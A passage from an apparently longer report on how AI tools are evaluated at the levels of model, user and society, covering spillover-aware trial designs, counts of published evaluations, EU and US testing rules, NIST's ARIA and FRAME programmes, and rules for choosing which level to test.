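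Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers were similar and still found an advantage for AI users, which they take as evidence that AI itself contributes. The comparison makes it less likely that earlier success explains the whole advantage, but it can't rule out differences that appeared later. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Even if AI causes the individual advantage, that advantage might disappear once many scientists use AI. Citations are limited, a little like the 20 interviews, because a paper can cite only so many others. If every scientist used AI and published three times as much, there would be more citations in total, but they would be spread over three times as many papers.

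The evidence that AI has narrowed science as a whole is weaker. The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. If a field covers 50 topics and gains a few hundred AI papers on five of them, the AI papers are narrower than the rest, but the field still covers 50 topics. The field becomes narrower only if the scientists who wrote those papers would otherwise have worked on other topics and nobody replaces them there.

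Scientists used AI most where data were abundant. AI may have drawn them towards those topics, or it may have been useless elsewhere. Some other findings suggest crowding. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, so more of them may have been doing overlapping work without engaging with one another. However, the research that followed from a typical AI paper was slightly broader than the research that followed from other papers.

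### Designs that can detect group effects

A trial can measure spillovers by assigning whole towns at random, giving the tool to everyone in some towns and to nobody in others. In the example of the 20 interviews, applicants in both kinds of town would average 20%, so the trial would correctly show no overall benefit.

Comparing towns with and without the tool works only if each town is a separate job market. If jobseekers with the tool take interviews in a neighbouring town without it, jobseekers there do worse and the tool looks better than it is. Online work may have no separate markets to assign. Town averages also don't show who gained and who lost within each town.

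Researchers can learn more by varying the share of people they treat. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, did this with a non-AI programme that helped young, educated jobseekers in France find work. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then randomly selected that share of its eligible jobseekers for the programme. This let them compare jobseekers who were not selected in areas with the programme to those in the 0% areas, whom they called the "super control group". Neither group received help, so any difference between the two is a spillover.

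After eight months, people in the programme were more likely to have found a stable job. But the gains did not last, and some of them seem to have been jobs that eligible jobseekers who got no help would otherwise have found, particularly where jobs were scarce. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. In an ordinary trial, the losses of the people without help would have made the programme look more successful than it was.

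This design can detect losses only among the people it follows. In *Job Placement and Displacement* (2012), a set of slides about the experiment, the researchers asked whether they had chosen the right labour market, since young graduates may also compete with other jobseekers.

A Danish experiment used the same design for automated advice. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) covers about 92,000 unemployed people who had to visit a government website every week. Some saw the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations, some saw suggested occupations that had suited similar workers, and some saw both. The share of people who received any of this advice varied at random between regions.

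In regions where fewer than half of jobseekers received advice, recipients' working hours and earnings rose by 8.5% to 9.5% over the following year as a result. Where more than three-quarters received advice, recipients did no better than the control group. Similar people had received similar advice and applied for the same jobs.

In the example of the 20 interviews, people without the tool lose the interviews that its users gain. In Denmark, the harm was to other people who had received advice, while the control group, if anything, did slightly better as more people were advised. Comparing only the people without advice across regions would therefore have missed the harm. When Altmann and colleagues ignored the regional shares and pooled everyone, the effects looked fairly small. A standard trial might have led the government to drop advice that works well when it reaches fewer people.

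*Staggered adoption* means introducing a tool in different places at different times, so that places still waiting can serve as the comparison. A company might add ten job centres each quarter until all 40 have its tool. This is often easier to arrange than a permanent control group, because everyone eventually gets the tool. But once the last ten centres join, after less than a year, there are none left to compare against, so an effect that takes two years to develop, such as employers no longer relying on cover letters, would not show.

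If managers choose the order, the early centres may also differ from the late ones. The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of anything that reaches every centre at once. Cui and colleagues had a similar problem because OpenAI released GPT-4 a month before Freelancer.com launched its button. They had to assume that GPT-4's effect on the two groups had settled within that month.

Researchers can use simulation to estimate what would happen under conditions nobody has observed. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used Freelancer.com data on coding jobs from before language models became common. They estimated how much effort workers of different ability put into their applications, how much employers valued ability and how well a tailored letter revealed it. They then calculated what would happen if letters revealed nothing and employers had to judge by price, reputation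 and other visible characteristics.

In this simulated market, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, partly because able workers tend to charge more and could no longer show that they were worth it. Hires per job fell by only 1.5%, so a platform that tracked its hiring rate might not notice that it was matching employers with less able workers.

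Cui and colleagues found no change in wages on the same platform, but this doesn't refute the simulation. The simulation assumes that letters tell employers nothing, while in the market Cui and colleagues studied, letters had lost about half of their influence on whom employers contacted. Their data on hiring rates also can't show whether employers hired less able people. However, the 19% and 14% figures depend on Galdin and Silbert's model of how employers behave. If employers found a new way to judge ability, such as a short paid test, the losses would be smaller.

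### When no untouched society is left

General chatbots are now available in almost every town, so researchers can rarely find a place without AI to use as a comparison. They can still randomly give some towns free subscriptions or training, but that measures only the effect of adding more AI.

Varying the share of users has a similar limit. Suppose the researchers can find only areas where 50% to 90% of applicants use AI. They could extend the trend back towards zero, but the estimate would be wrong if most of the change happened below 50%. For example, if employers stopped reading cover letters once a fifth of applicants used AI, employers in every area studied would already have stopped, and comparing the areas would show no effect on how employers hire.

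Even if places adopt AI at different times, old records may be the only remaining evidence of places without it. Researchers can compare those records with the present, but they then have to separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that changed in the meantime. They can also simulate a society without AI, but they can't check the simulation against a real one.

Correlated errors are easier to study because researchers don't need to find a town without AI for comparison. They can send the same 1,000 applications to ten screening systems and count how many qualified people all ten reject. The systems' owners would have to allow this, since employers don't normally see each other's decisions. To learn whether AI has made shared rejections more common, researchers would also need to know how often human recruiters used to reject the same people, and few employers will have kept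 those records.

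## Who tests at each level, and what the rules require

Most published tests of AI examine the model or the finished product, and few examine its effects on users or society. Weidinger and colleagues reviewed safety evaluations of generative AI in 2023 and classified 85.6% as tests of capability, 9.1% as tests of human interaction and 5.3% as tests of systemic impact.

A count like this is easy to misread because it gives the AI Consult trial, with its 9,691 patients, the same weight as a list of prompts that someone wrote in a week. Capability tests are cheap and quick to repeat, so they would outnumber trials even if researchers cared equally about both. Reviewers who search for "safety evaluations" may also miss a study of jobs by labour economists, who don't usually call their work that.

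Newer counts exist, but none of them repeats the 2023 review. Each counts something different.

### What the newer counts measure

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures that researchers had proposed for judging whether AI meets ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. They recorded which part of the AI system each measure examines: 57.3% examine the model, 42.6% the output, 25.4% the interaction between user and output, and 16.2% the data. The shares add up to more than 100% because one measure can examine several parts.

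Testing hasn't necessarily shifted towards users, even though a quarter of measures involve them, compared with 9.1% of evaluations. Two-fifths of the measures involving users concern trust, which is hard to measure without asking or watching a person. Of the fairness measures, 87.5% examine the model or its output. The count also includes proposed measures, whether or not anyone uses them, so a paper with six formulas for fairness adds six measures. The main literature search stopped at August 2023, too early to include much work on chatbots.

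*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. Each was scored for detail on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 results with little explanation and 3 enough detail to understand the test. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

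Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies topic by topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers. A peer-reviewed paper about bias will describe its bias test in detail but usually leave out carbon emissions. An average as high as 2.64 suggests that such omissions did not lower the outside studies' scores, whereas a developer's report that left out emissions scored zero on that topic.

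The scores also measure how fully someone described a test, not how good the test was. Despite the paper's title, researchers can study all seven topics before anyone deploys the model. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on use, such as inequality and changes in the labour market, so a developer could score 3 on every topic without having studied any users.

The trend over time is still informative because the scoring stayed constant. Developers' average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, so they evidently knew how to report these costs and stopped doing so. Reuel and colleagues also describe a decline in reporting on bias, visible when they track individual companies such as Meta. But the average bias reporting score across all developers was 1.09 in the last quarter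 they studied, the highest since early 2023, so that decline may not have lasted.

Radiology has the best count over time because researchers applied the same scheme twice. A 2021 review by van Leeuwen and colleagues sorted the peer-reviewed evidence on 100 products by levels adapted from Fryback and Thornbury, and a 2025 update did the same for 173 products. The table shows the highest level that any paper on each product reached.

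| Highest level of evidence | 100 products, 2020 | 173 products, 2023 | 85 products in both reviews, 2020 | The same 85, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 34% | 61% | 19% |
| Levels 1 and 2 (the software alone) | 18% | 35% | 19% | 39% |
| Levels 3 to 6 (from diagnosis to society) | 18% | 31% | 20% | 43% |

The share of products with higher-level evidence rose a good deal, but the share of papers at those levels rose only from 22% to 24%. Researchers published far more papers of every kind, so they covered more products without much changing the levels they studied.

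Levels 3 to 6 are also a mixed group. One small user study, in which radiologists read scans with and without the software, is enough to put a product in it, so the 31% is not the share of products shown to help patients. The count also excluded products that had left the market by 2023. If those products had weaker evidence, excluding them made the rest look better. However, the review stopped at March 2023 and missed two large studies of AI in breast cancer screening, which made the evidence look weaker.

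### Dividing the work

Weidinger and colleagues propose that each group should be mainly responsible for the layer it can test best. Model developers would test capability, companies that build applications would test human interaction, and public bodies would take the lead on testing systemic impact.

This is a sensible starting point for the job-application tool. The company that trained the model can test whether it invents facts, but may not know that anyone is using it to write cover letters. The company that sells the tool can see which sentences jobseekers delete. Neither can find out whether vacancies across the country fill faster, but a labour ministry might be able to.

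One objection to this division is that it lets developers disown the broader effects of their models. A developer could publish excellent capability tests, say that testing effects on society is someone else's job, and leave that work to a ministry with no budget for it. If nobody did the work, the developer could still use the division as an excuse.

The reply is that developers lack the access and authority to measure these effects. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, distinguish upstream information, about how a model was built, from downstream information, about what happens when people use it. Developers hold the upstream information, but the downstream information is spread among the organisations that deploy AI, and often nobody collects it, even when the developer sells the product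 itself. A developer also can't order ten employers to hand over their lists of rejected applicants, and most people probably wouldn't want it to have that power.

I think the reply is right about who should do the measuring, but it doesn't excuse developers from helping. A ministry that studies the labour market needs to know how many people use the tool and when the model behind it changed, and only the companies can tell it. Reuel and colleagues observe that outsiders also depend on developers for facts about computing power, costs and data workers. The reply is weaker still for a company such as OpenAI, which trains models and runs a chatbot on them. Such a company has the records of an application developer and should have the same duties.

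Poor information sharing delayed later audits at Michigan's unemployment agency, whose MIDAS system wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud. Kalkar and colleagues recount that the agency relied on an outside developer to answer requests for data and failed to give the state's auditor complete and credible records in time.

Paying for tests raises a similar problem. AI companies currently choose and pay their own outside evaluators, so evaluators who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could go elsewhere if they disliked a rating. Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a compulsory fund, whose administrators would choose the evaluator. That would make a favourable result harder to buy, but moving testing to a higher level would also require a law specifying what evaluators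 must test.

### What the law makes companies test

One developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." If that is typical, the wording of the rules strongly influences which levels get tested.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties at three points between the model and its use.

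| What the duty covers | Who carries it out | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" | The model's developer | Evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and reduce the risks |
| A high-risk AI system | The company that puts the system on the market | Test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance for its intended purpose |
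| A particular use of certain high-risk systems | The organisation that uses the system | Write a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use |

A general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of task. All developers of these models must document them, with some exceptions for open-source models, and give companies that build on them the information they need. The heavier duties in the table apply to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

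The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health, safety and society as a whole. The Act is therefore concerned with harm at the society level, but it requires the developer to evaluate the model. Testing the model can work if dangerous capabilities are a good warning of such harm. It works less well for harms that depend on how many people use the model and what they use it for.

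Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its purpose. Software that an employer uses to filter job applications is on the Act's high-risk list, but a tool that helps jobseekers write letters is not, although both might run on the same model. The employer's software must be accurate enough for its purpose, and people must be able to oversee it. Its provider must also keep collecting data on its performance once it is in use.

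The fundamental rights impact assessment comes closest to the outcome level. In it, the organisation describes how it will use the system, which groups of people the system could affect, what harm they might suffer and what it will do if something goes wrong. Public bodies must write one, as must private companies that provide public services or use AI to judge people's credit or price their life or health insurance. A city council that filters applicants with AI would need an assessment, but a supermarket chain with the same software would not.

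Despite its name, this assessment is a forecast, not an impact evaluation. The Act also treats each system separately, so correlated errors between different employers' products could go unnoticed.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act as passed set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the rules on most high-risk systems and for the impact assessments. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by safety rules, such as medical devices.

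In the United States, recent laws have concentrated on the model. Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to have independent auditors examine their assessments of catastrophic risk every year from 2028. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, creates a process for the state to approve independent verification organisations, but no company has to use one. The exception is Connecticut's HB 5222, which starts a pilot where up to five approved organisations assess AI systems. Companies that pass can use the result as evidence if someone sues them.

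Kalkar and colleagues classified by level eight enacted or proposed US measures on independent verification. Three cover the model, one covers mainly the model, and one covers the system. The other three don't specify a level or only commission a study. None focuses on users, outcomes or society. These labels simplify a little, since an audit of a developer's risk assessments also examines how the company works. Two of the paper's four authors run a project that tests AI in use, so they have an interest in laws that would create demand for such testing.

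Even so, lawmakers have good reasons to start with the model. They can identify the few companies that train the most advanced ones, and they need to judge whether a model is safe to release before it causes a catastrophe. But these rules leave out ordinary harms. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which the government would step in only over an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Hiring software that unfairly rejects a thousand people would not meet that threshold.

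Frequent releases are another difficulty. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at the leading companies, so a yearly audit of one version could miss the next five. They want each finding to apply only to a stated version, use and group of users. That would make findings more accurate but multiply the number of tests, as happened with the combinations of models and scaffolds. They accept that not every tool needs independent verification and would reserve it for uses where the harm could be serious or hard to reverse.

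### Three kinds of tester in ARIA

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods, has tried testing the same applications in several ways. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, with three levels:

- **Model testing:** NIST runs a fixed list of prompts to confirm what the application can do.
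- **Red teaming:** People try to make the application break its rules.
- **Field testing:** People use the application as they might in ordinary life.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. The three tasks were harmless stand-ins for riskier ones. In one, the application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. In another, it had to plan meals around a user's diet, and in the third, it had to give travel advice without inventing facts.

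NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. The scores are based on trained annotators' judgements of the conversations and, where people did the testing, on questionnaires. They run from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel advice | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
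| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The television application looked best in model testing and worst with ordinary users, while the meal planner did the reverse. Someone who ran only the fixed prompts would have been too confident about the television application and too worried about the meal planner. In all three cases the overall score is the worst of the three results, so a good result at one level can't offset a bad one at another.

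These figures only illustrate the method. Model testing used three prompts for the television task and eight for the meal planner, including requests for burgers "the more raw, the better" and for a patient with coeliac disease. Field testers chose their own questions, which may have been easier. The meal planner's improvement could therefore come from the different questions rather than from anything users did. NIST also warns against comparing the applications, because they did different tasks.

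ARIA's levels also cover a narrower range than their names suggest. Model testing examines the finished application, not the model alone. Red teaming changes the tester's intentions but doesn't include any more of the real world in the test. Field testing comes closest to a user study. Participants report in a questionnaire how likely they are to cook the recommended meal, but nobody checks whether they cook it or whether it makes them ill.

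According to NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document*, the programme might later examine wider effects, such as effects on the workforce, if it has the resources. So far it has moved towards helping others run similar tests, and in September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

The agency has also started a programme that tests models alone, without users. In AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July, developers can volunteer their models for testing on data the models have not seen, so that a model can't score well just because the answers were in its training data (NIST, 2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports the agency's warning that early scores may not predict performance across real uses.

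### FRAME's plan to study use on a large scale

Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters, who helped design ARIA, now lead the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), a project based at Virginia State University that focuses on users. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the plan for it. Schwartz and Waters want to help people such as hospital managers and heads of government agencies, who have to decide whether to adopt AI and have little information besides benchmark scores.

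The plan relies on panels of thousands of people who do realistic tasks online with commercial AI products. Participants report what they did with the answers, and FRAME records whether they used the AI, overruled it, or gave up and went back to their old way of working. A scripted chatbot session covers the same tasks without people. If it succeeds at tasks the panel struggles with, the difference gives an idea of how much the results depend on the users.

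Schwartz and Waters use Waters's term "user entropy" for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and fit AI into their work. They define it only in words, unlike entropy in information theory, which has an exact formula. Their main point is that most tests treat this variety as noise and try to remove it, whereas a manager needs to know about it. For example, a manager would want to introduce a tool that saves everyone ten minutes a day differently from one that saves half the staff an hour and slows the rest down by forty minutes, even though both save ten minutes on average.

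They also sort evidence into three layers. Abstract knowledge is what a model can do in principle, which benchmarks measure. Contextual knowledge comes from a particular place, such as a pilot in one office. Systematic knowledge comes from following many places over time. In one workplace they describe, benchmarks might have led managers to expect time savings, but researchers who observed the staff found that they took on more tasks and that their work became more intense and fragmented. One such study is contextual, and similar findings from many workplaces would be systematic.

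Studying many offices instead of one makes a finding more general, but it doesn't show what would have happened otherwise. Schwartz and Waters intend to use quasi-experiments, which would help, but their three layers don't separate evidence about what causes an outcome from evidence about how common it is.

The "real-world" panels also rely on simulated work. To protect private data, FRAME won't use records from inside organisations. It will recreate their work as practice scenarios and recruit suitable people, such as qualified nurses, to do them. This would be a large and fairly realistic user study, but it couldn't measure whether patients recover, because the nurses would be working through invented cases. FRAME also hopes to track effects on culture and society by repeating its panels over time. That could reveal changes in the participants, but it would miss spillovers to people who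 never use AI.

Sponsors pay for the trials and can propose questions, but the university's policies govern the methods and what FRAME publishes. These policies protect a study once it has begun, but a question that no sponsor wants to pay for may never be studied.

Neither the white paper nor Virginia State University's *FRAME* page reports results from a trial of FRAME's method. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues, who include both of FRAME's leaders, said its methods still needed to be refined and validated.

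## How to choose the level for a decision

Few organisations have the resources to test a tool at every level, so they have to choose. Two sensible rules for choosing often point to different levels. The first is to test at the level of the claim, so if a seller says that patients will live longer, the test should measure whether they do. The second is to start at the lowest level where a result could change the decision, and go higher only if the choice is still open.

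### Testing at the level of the claim

The first rule holds because a claim about one level can be false even if the tool passes every test at the levels below, and a test supports a claim only if its result could have counted against the claim. A claim about patients' health therefore needs a test that measures patients' health.

Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012), in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, complain that doctors and patients assume medical tests are accurate, safe and effective, but researchers rarely run randomised trials of them. More often, researchers measure only how well a test detects disease.

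Evidence from several levels can add up to the same conclusion as a direct test of the outcome, which is the best objection to always requiring one. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes in diagnostic test evaluation* (Staub, Lord and colleagues, 2012) sets out two conditions under which a change in doctors' decisions can stand in for a change in patients' health: the new test has to be more accurate than the old one, and the changed decisions have to be good for patients. A new test that finds more people who need a proven drug may then not need its own outcome trial.

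A defender of the rule can reply that this evidence includes the original trial of the drug, which did test outcomes. That trial also has to apply to the extra patients, who may be less ill than the ones doctors were already finding. In Staub and colleagues' example, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) found small breast tumours that other scans had missed, and women often had more extensive surgery as a result. Nobody was sure that the extra surgery helped them. So the rule still holds in a weaker form, which requires that somebody has tested the last step, from treatment to outcome, in patients like the extra ones.

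When a decision depends on effects nobody can observe yet, such as what a new product will do to society, the decision-maker can still follow the rule by making a smaller claim. The company with the job-application tool can sell it by saying that the letters contain fewer mistakes, though it can't say that the tool improves the labour market.

### Testing at the lowest level that could change the decision

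Under the second rule, a test isn't worth paying for if no possible result would change what anyone does, at least for the decision at hand. Higher-level tests also tend to cost more, take longer and leave more doubt about whether the tool caused the result. *Measuring the impact of diagnostic tests on patient management decisions within three clinical trials* (Mallett, Taylor and Batnagar, 2020) lists similar problems with trials of diagnostic tests, which need many patients and may produce results only after the test or the treatment has changed.

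A rough version of the rule is that a test is worth running if

p × G > C

where p is the probability that the result changes the decision, G is the average gain from the better decision, and C is the cost of the test, including the cost of waiting.

Suppose a trial of patient outcomes would cost $2 million. A hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that the result would change its decision, and that the change would save $5 million. The trial is worth 0.1 × $5 million, or $500,000, to the hospital, so it should not pay for it. For a health service buying the same tool for 100 such hospitals, the trial is worth $50 million. The right level therefore depends on who is deciding, even when the tool and the claim are the same. If the 100 hospitals buy separately, they should consider sharing the cost of a trial that none of them would fund alone.

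But p and G are guesses. A manager who already wants the tool can guess that no result would matter, and a company that sells it may gain nothing by discovering that it fails. Either may also leave out of G the losses of other people, such as patients' families.

The decision-maker can partly remedy this by writing down, before the test, which results would lead to which choice. Someone with no stake in the sale can then check whether the estimates were reasonable. This doesn't help if everyone misunderstands how the levels are connected. For example, a hospital could follow its written rule and reject the weak X-ray tool on accuracy alone, even though the tool found nodules that the hospital's radiologist missed.

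I think the two rules conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about what people may claim and the second about which tests they should pay for. A hospital can reasonably buy a tool after a user study, as long as it doesn't claim that the tool saves lives. The rules still conflict when a decision depends on a claim that nobody can test in time.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in 1980 that people can still control a technology early on, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

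Decision-makers who wait for evidence of AI's effects on society may miss the period when change is easy, while those who act on early tests of a model risk restricting the wrong thing. According to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too slowly may expose citizens to harm, and those that act without enough technical understanding may design measures badly.

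The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that history refutes its extreme version, that adequate control is impossible. Governments have often managed the pollution from new machines fairly well, because scientists already understood the pollutants. They have also managed aviation and nuclear power better than many people expected in the 1970s. In those industries, competent organisations ran a limited number of sites or standardised designs, with several layers of protection against a single failure.

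According to the same article, control is harder when the risk depends on how people and institutions respond, or when a technology has broad and loosely defined capabilities. Both conditions apply to AI's effect on jobs. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a drug is closer to the easy cases, because doctors already know what an overdose does.

Collingridge's remedies mostly aim to keep it easy to change course. Genus and Stirling mention keeping several technical options available, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Someone buying AI could apply this by signing a one-year contract, starting with two departments, and making sure staff can still do the work without the tool.

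These precautions cost money, since the buyer may have to maintain two ways of working, but they also reduce the evidence the buyer needs. A hospital that can switch a tool off tomorrow can accept weaker evidence than one that has already dismissed the people who used to do the job.

### Working backwards from the outcome

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* tells evaluators to begin with a theory of change, a written account of how the tool should lead to the intended result. It covers the resources used, what the tool produces, the early and long-term results, and the assumptions that connect them. It also lists risks and side effects. Evaluators can identify these in a "pre-mortem", where the team imagines that the project has failed and suggests reasons why.

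Writing out the steps helps with choosing a level because each assumption is a point where a good result at a lower level might have no effect at a higher one. It doesn't guarantee a good measure, as one of the guidance's own hypothetical cases shows. An AI system flags possible fraud in grant applications, and officers make the final decision. In a randomised trial with about 20,000 applications in each group, officers reject 10% with the AI and 5% without it. Applicants overturn the same share of rejections on appeal in both groups. According to the guidance, this suggests that the AI did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applications.

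When rejections double and the same share is overturned, the number of proven mistakes also doubles. Suppose applicants get 4% of rejections overturned in each group. Officers without the AI rejected 1,000 applications, so 40 rejections were overturned. Officers with it rejected 2,000, so 80 were. For that number to stay at 40, the share overturned would have had to fall to 2%. The extra rejections may still be worth it if most of them stop fraud, but the department should know that it is accepting more mistaken rejections in exchange.

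Evaluators also have to find out which results people care about. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose doing this before choosing a measure. Their hypothetical case is a rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants AI to rank applicants for a safety-critical control-room job. Evaluators would interview managers and the staff who screen applications, map how hiring works now, and ask what would count as success or harm.

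They would then turn each concern into something observable. To find out whether employees over-rely on the tool, for example, they would ask how often staff override the ranking and whether staff read the AI's summary before the application. They would record the results in a short "context brief", along with what nobody knows yet.

The right level for a test depends on the question. To find out whether busy staff will trust whichever applicant the software ranks first, someone has to watch them at work, because testing the software alone can't show this. Questions about the software's own behaviour, such as whether it ranks the same applicant the same way twice, need only a computer. Holmes and colleagues therefore reject any fixed hierarchy of methods.

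This is a good way to avoid measuring something just because the data are available, but it depends on decent internal records and on skills that many organisations lack. Holmes and colleagues have not yet applied it in a real deployment, so there is no evidence that it leads to better decisions.

### Checking whether other people do their part

A theory of change that follows only the user can miss the reason a tool fails. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* gives three situations in which this is likely:

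- The user isn't the person the tool should benefit, as when a midwife uses it on behalf of a pregnant woman.
- The tool changes the work of people who never touch it. A teacher might prepare less for a topic because an AI tutor seems to cover it.
- The tool depends on other systems, such as health records that have to carry its warnings to the right doctor.

Suppose an AI tool correctly identifies high-risk pregnancies and midwives refer the women to hospital. The referrals don't help if the women have no transport or the hospital has no beds. Tests of the model and its users would still look good, and a trial of outcomes would show no effect but not the reason for it.

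In a process evaluation, evaluators look for such breaks by comparing what happened during delivery with the plan. They use records, interviews and observation to check whether the right people did the right things at the right time. They do not estimate the tool's effect. IDinsight cites the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of salt, sugar and water for people with diarrhoea. The mixture worked, but its use spread slowly because clinics preferred drips and distribution was poor. The therapy succeeded after programmes trained mothers and community health workers to prepare the mixture themselves.

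IDinsight wants satisfactory delivery to be a precondition for an impact evaluation, so that nobody blames the AI for a missing ambulance. That is fair if the question is whether the tool can work. But if a ministry wants to know what will happen in ordinary clinics, where ambulances are often missing, the results of a trial restricted to clinics with satisfactory delivery would be too optimistic.

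### What to do before an expensive trial

The Center for Global Development's playbook sets a minimum for each of its four levels.

| Playbook level | Minimum test |
|---|---|
| Model | Two or three criteria, including a safety measure, with pass marks set before deployment. Experts review answers to at least 30 to 50 realistic questions. |
| Product | Automatic records of how many people use the product once and how many use it repeatedly. The team tries out improvements on some users. |
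| User | The change in thinking or behaviour that matters most to the decision, measured by both behaviour and a short survey. The team also tracks an early sign of harm and checks its measures against something outside the product. |
| Impact | A comparison group, a large enough sample (including for important subgroups), one frozen version or a few versions, and data on costs. |

These minimums are a place to start, and the first is too low to show that a product is safe. If a health chatbot answers 1% of questions with dangerous advice, a random set of 50 questions has about a 61% chance of revealing none of it. Over a year of a million questions, the chatbot would give dangerous advice 10,000 times.

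The playbook also warns against starting the top level too soon. Abrol and colleagues advise funders to ask for results on the model, such as how often it makes things up, before they demand a trial of outcomes. The Agency Fund says such trials often cost millions of dollars. It recommends them when the lower levels look strong, somebody is considering wider use, the staff have time, and the team is confident that the product works. In FarmerChat's survey, most users reported acting on its advice, which gave the team enough confidence to commit to trials. The Center for Global Development stresses that the survey does not replace the trials.

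This advice is sound for a new product with a few hundred users, but I find it less convincing for one that already has a million. If early results for the larger product are weak, its users may be losing time or coming to harm, which is a reason to measure outcomes sooner. And if only confident teams run trials, the most doubtful products may never get one.

The Agency Fund suggests that teams prepare for a trial from the start by planning for a group that doesn't get the product, or for a staged introduction. A well-timed trial can lead directly to a decision. Abrol and colleagues describe a randomised evaluation, in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, of Letrus, an AI platform that gives feedback on school essays. Students who used it scored higher on national writing tests than those who did not, and the state then expanded Letrus to all its schools.

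### When the tool keeps changing

By the end of a year-long trial, the version tested may no longer exist. The simplest solution is to freeze the version for everyone in the trial. Researchers then know exactly what they tested, but buyers may never be able to get that version. If researchers let the company update the tool, they learn the effect of access to a changing product, which is closer to what most buyers get. The Agency Fund recommends labelling every version and keeping some users on the original one, so researchers can still tell what changed.

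The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises matching evaluations to the stages of a project. Evaluators use quick methods during small internal trials and pilots, then measure longer-term effects after the full rollout, and repeat this if the tool or its setting changes a lot. In each report, they should name the AI model and say how far the findings might hold at a larger scale.

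Fast deployment can also leave evaluators without a baseline, the record of how things were before the tool was in use. A department can install a chatbot in a week, and after that nobody can measure how long staff took without it. Some AI does work that nobody did before, or work that is hard to score, such as judging whether a briefing note is good. The guidance advises evaluators to decide early which few facts they will need most and to check whether existing systems already record them.

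IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* argues against giving up slow trials altogether. It proposes running one trial once the product is stable, then comparing each new version with the last in quick experiments among users. If the final outcome takes too long to appear, these experiments can use an earlier measure that the trial has shown to be related to it. The team can add the gains to the trial's estimate, as long as the product, its users and the world around them have not changed too much.

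Suppose an AI tutor raised test scores by 10 points in the original trial, and two updates each added 2 points, for a total of 14. Meanwhile, pupils without the tutor have started using free chatbots, which raise their scores by 9 points. If the tutor's own pupils get no extra benefit from chatbots, the tutor's advantage is now 5 points. Experiments that compare versions of the tutor can't detect this drop, because every pupil in them has the tutor. IDinsight recommends a new trial with an untreated control group when such changes seem likely.

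### Five questions to ask

The two rules and the published advice suggest five questions, which a decision-maker can answer before choosing a test.

1. **What is the decision?** List the real options, including a pilot or a partial release, and how hard each would be to reverse.
2. **What claim does the decision rest on?** Name the people, the comparison and the period.
3. **At which level could that claim be false even though the tool passes every lower test?** This is the level to test, unless good evidence from elsewhere already covers it.
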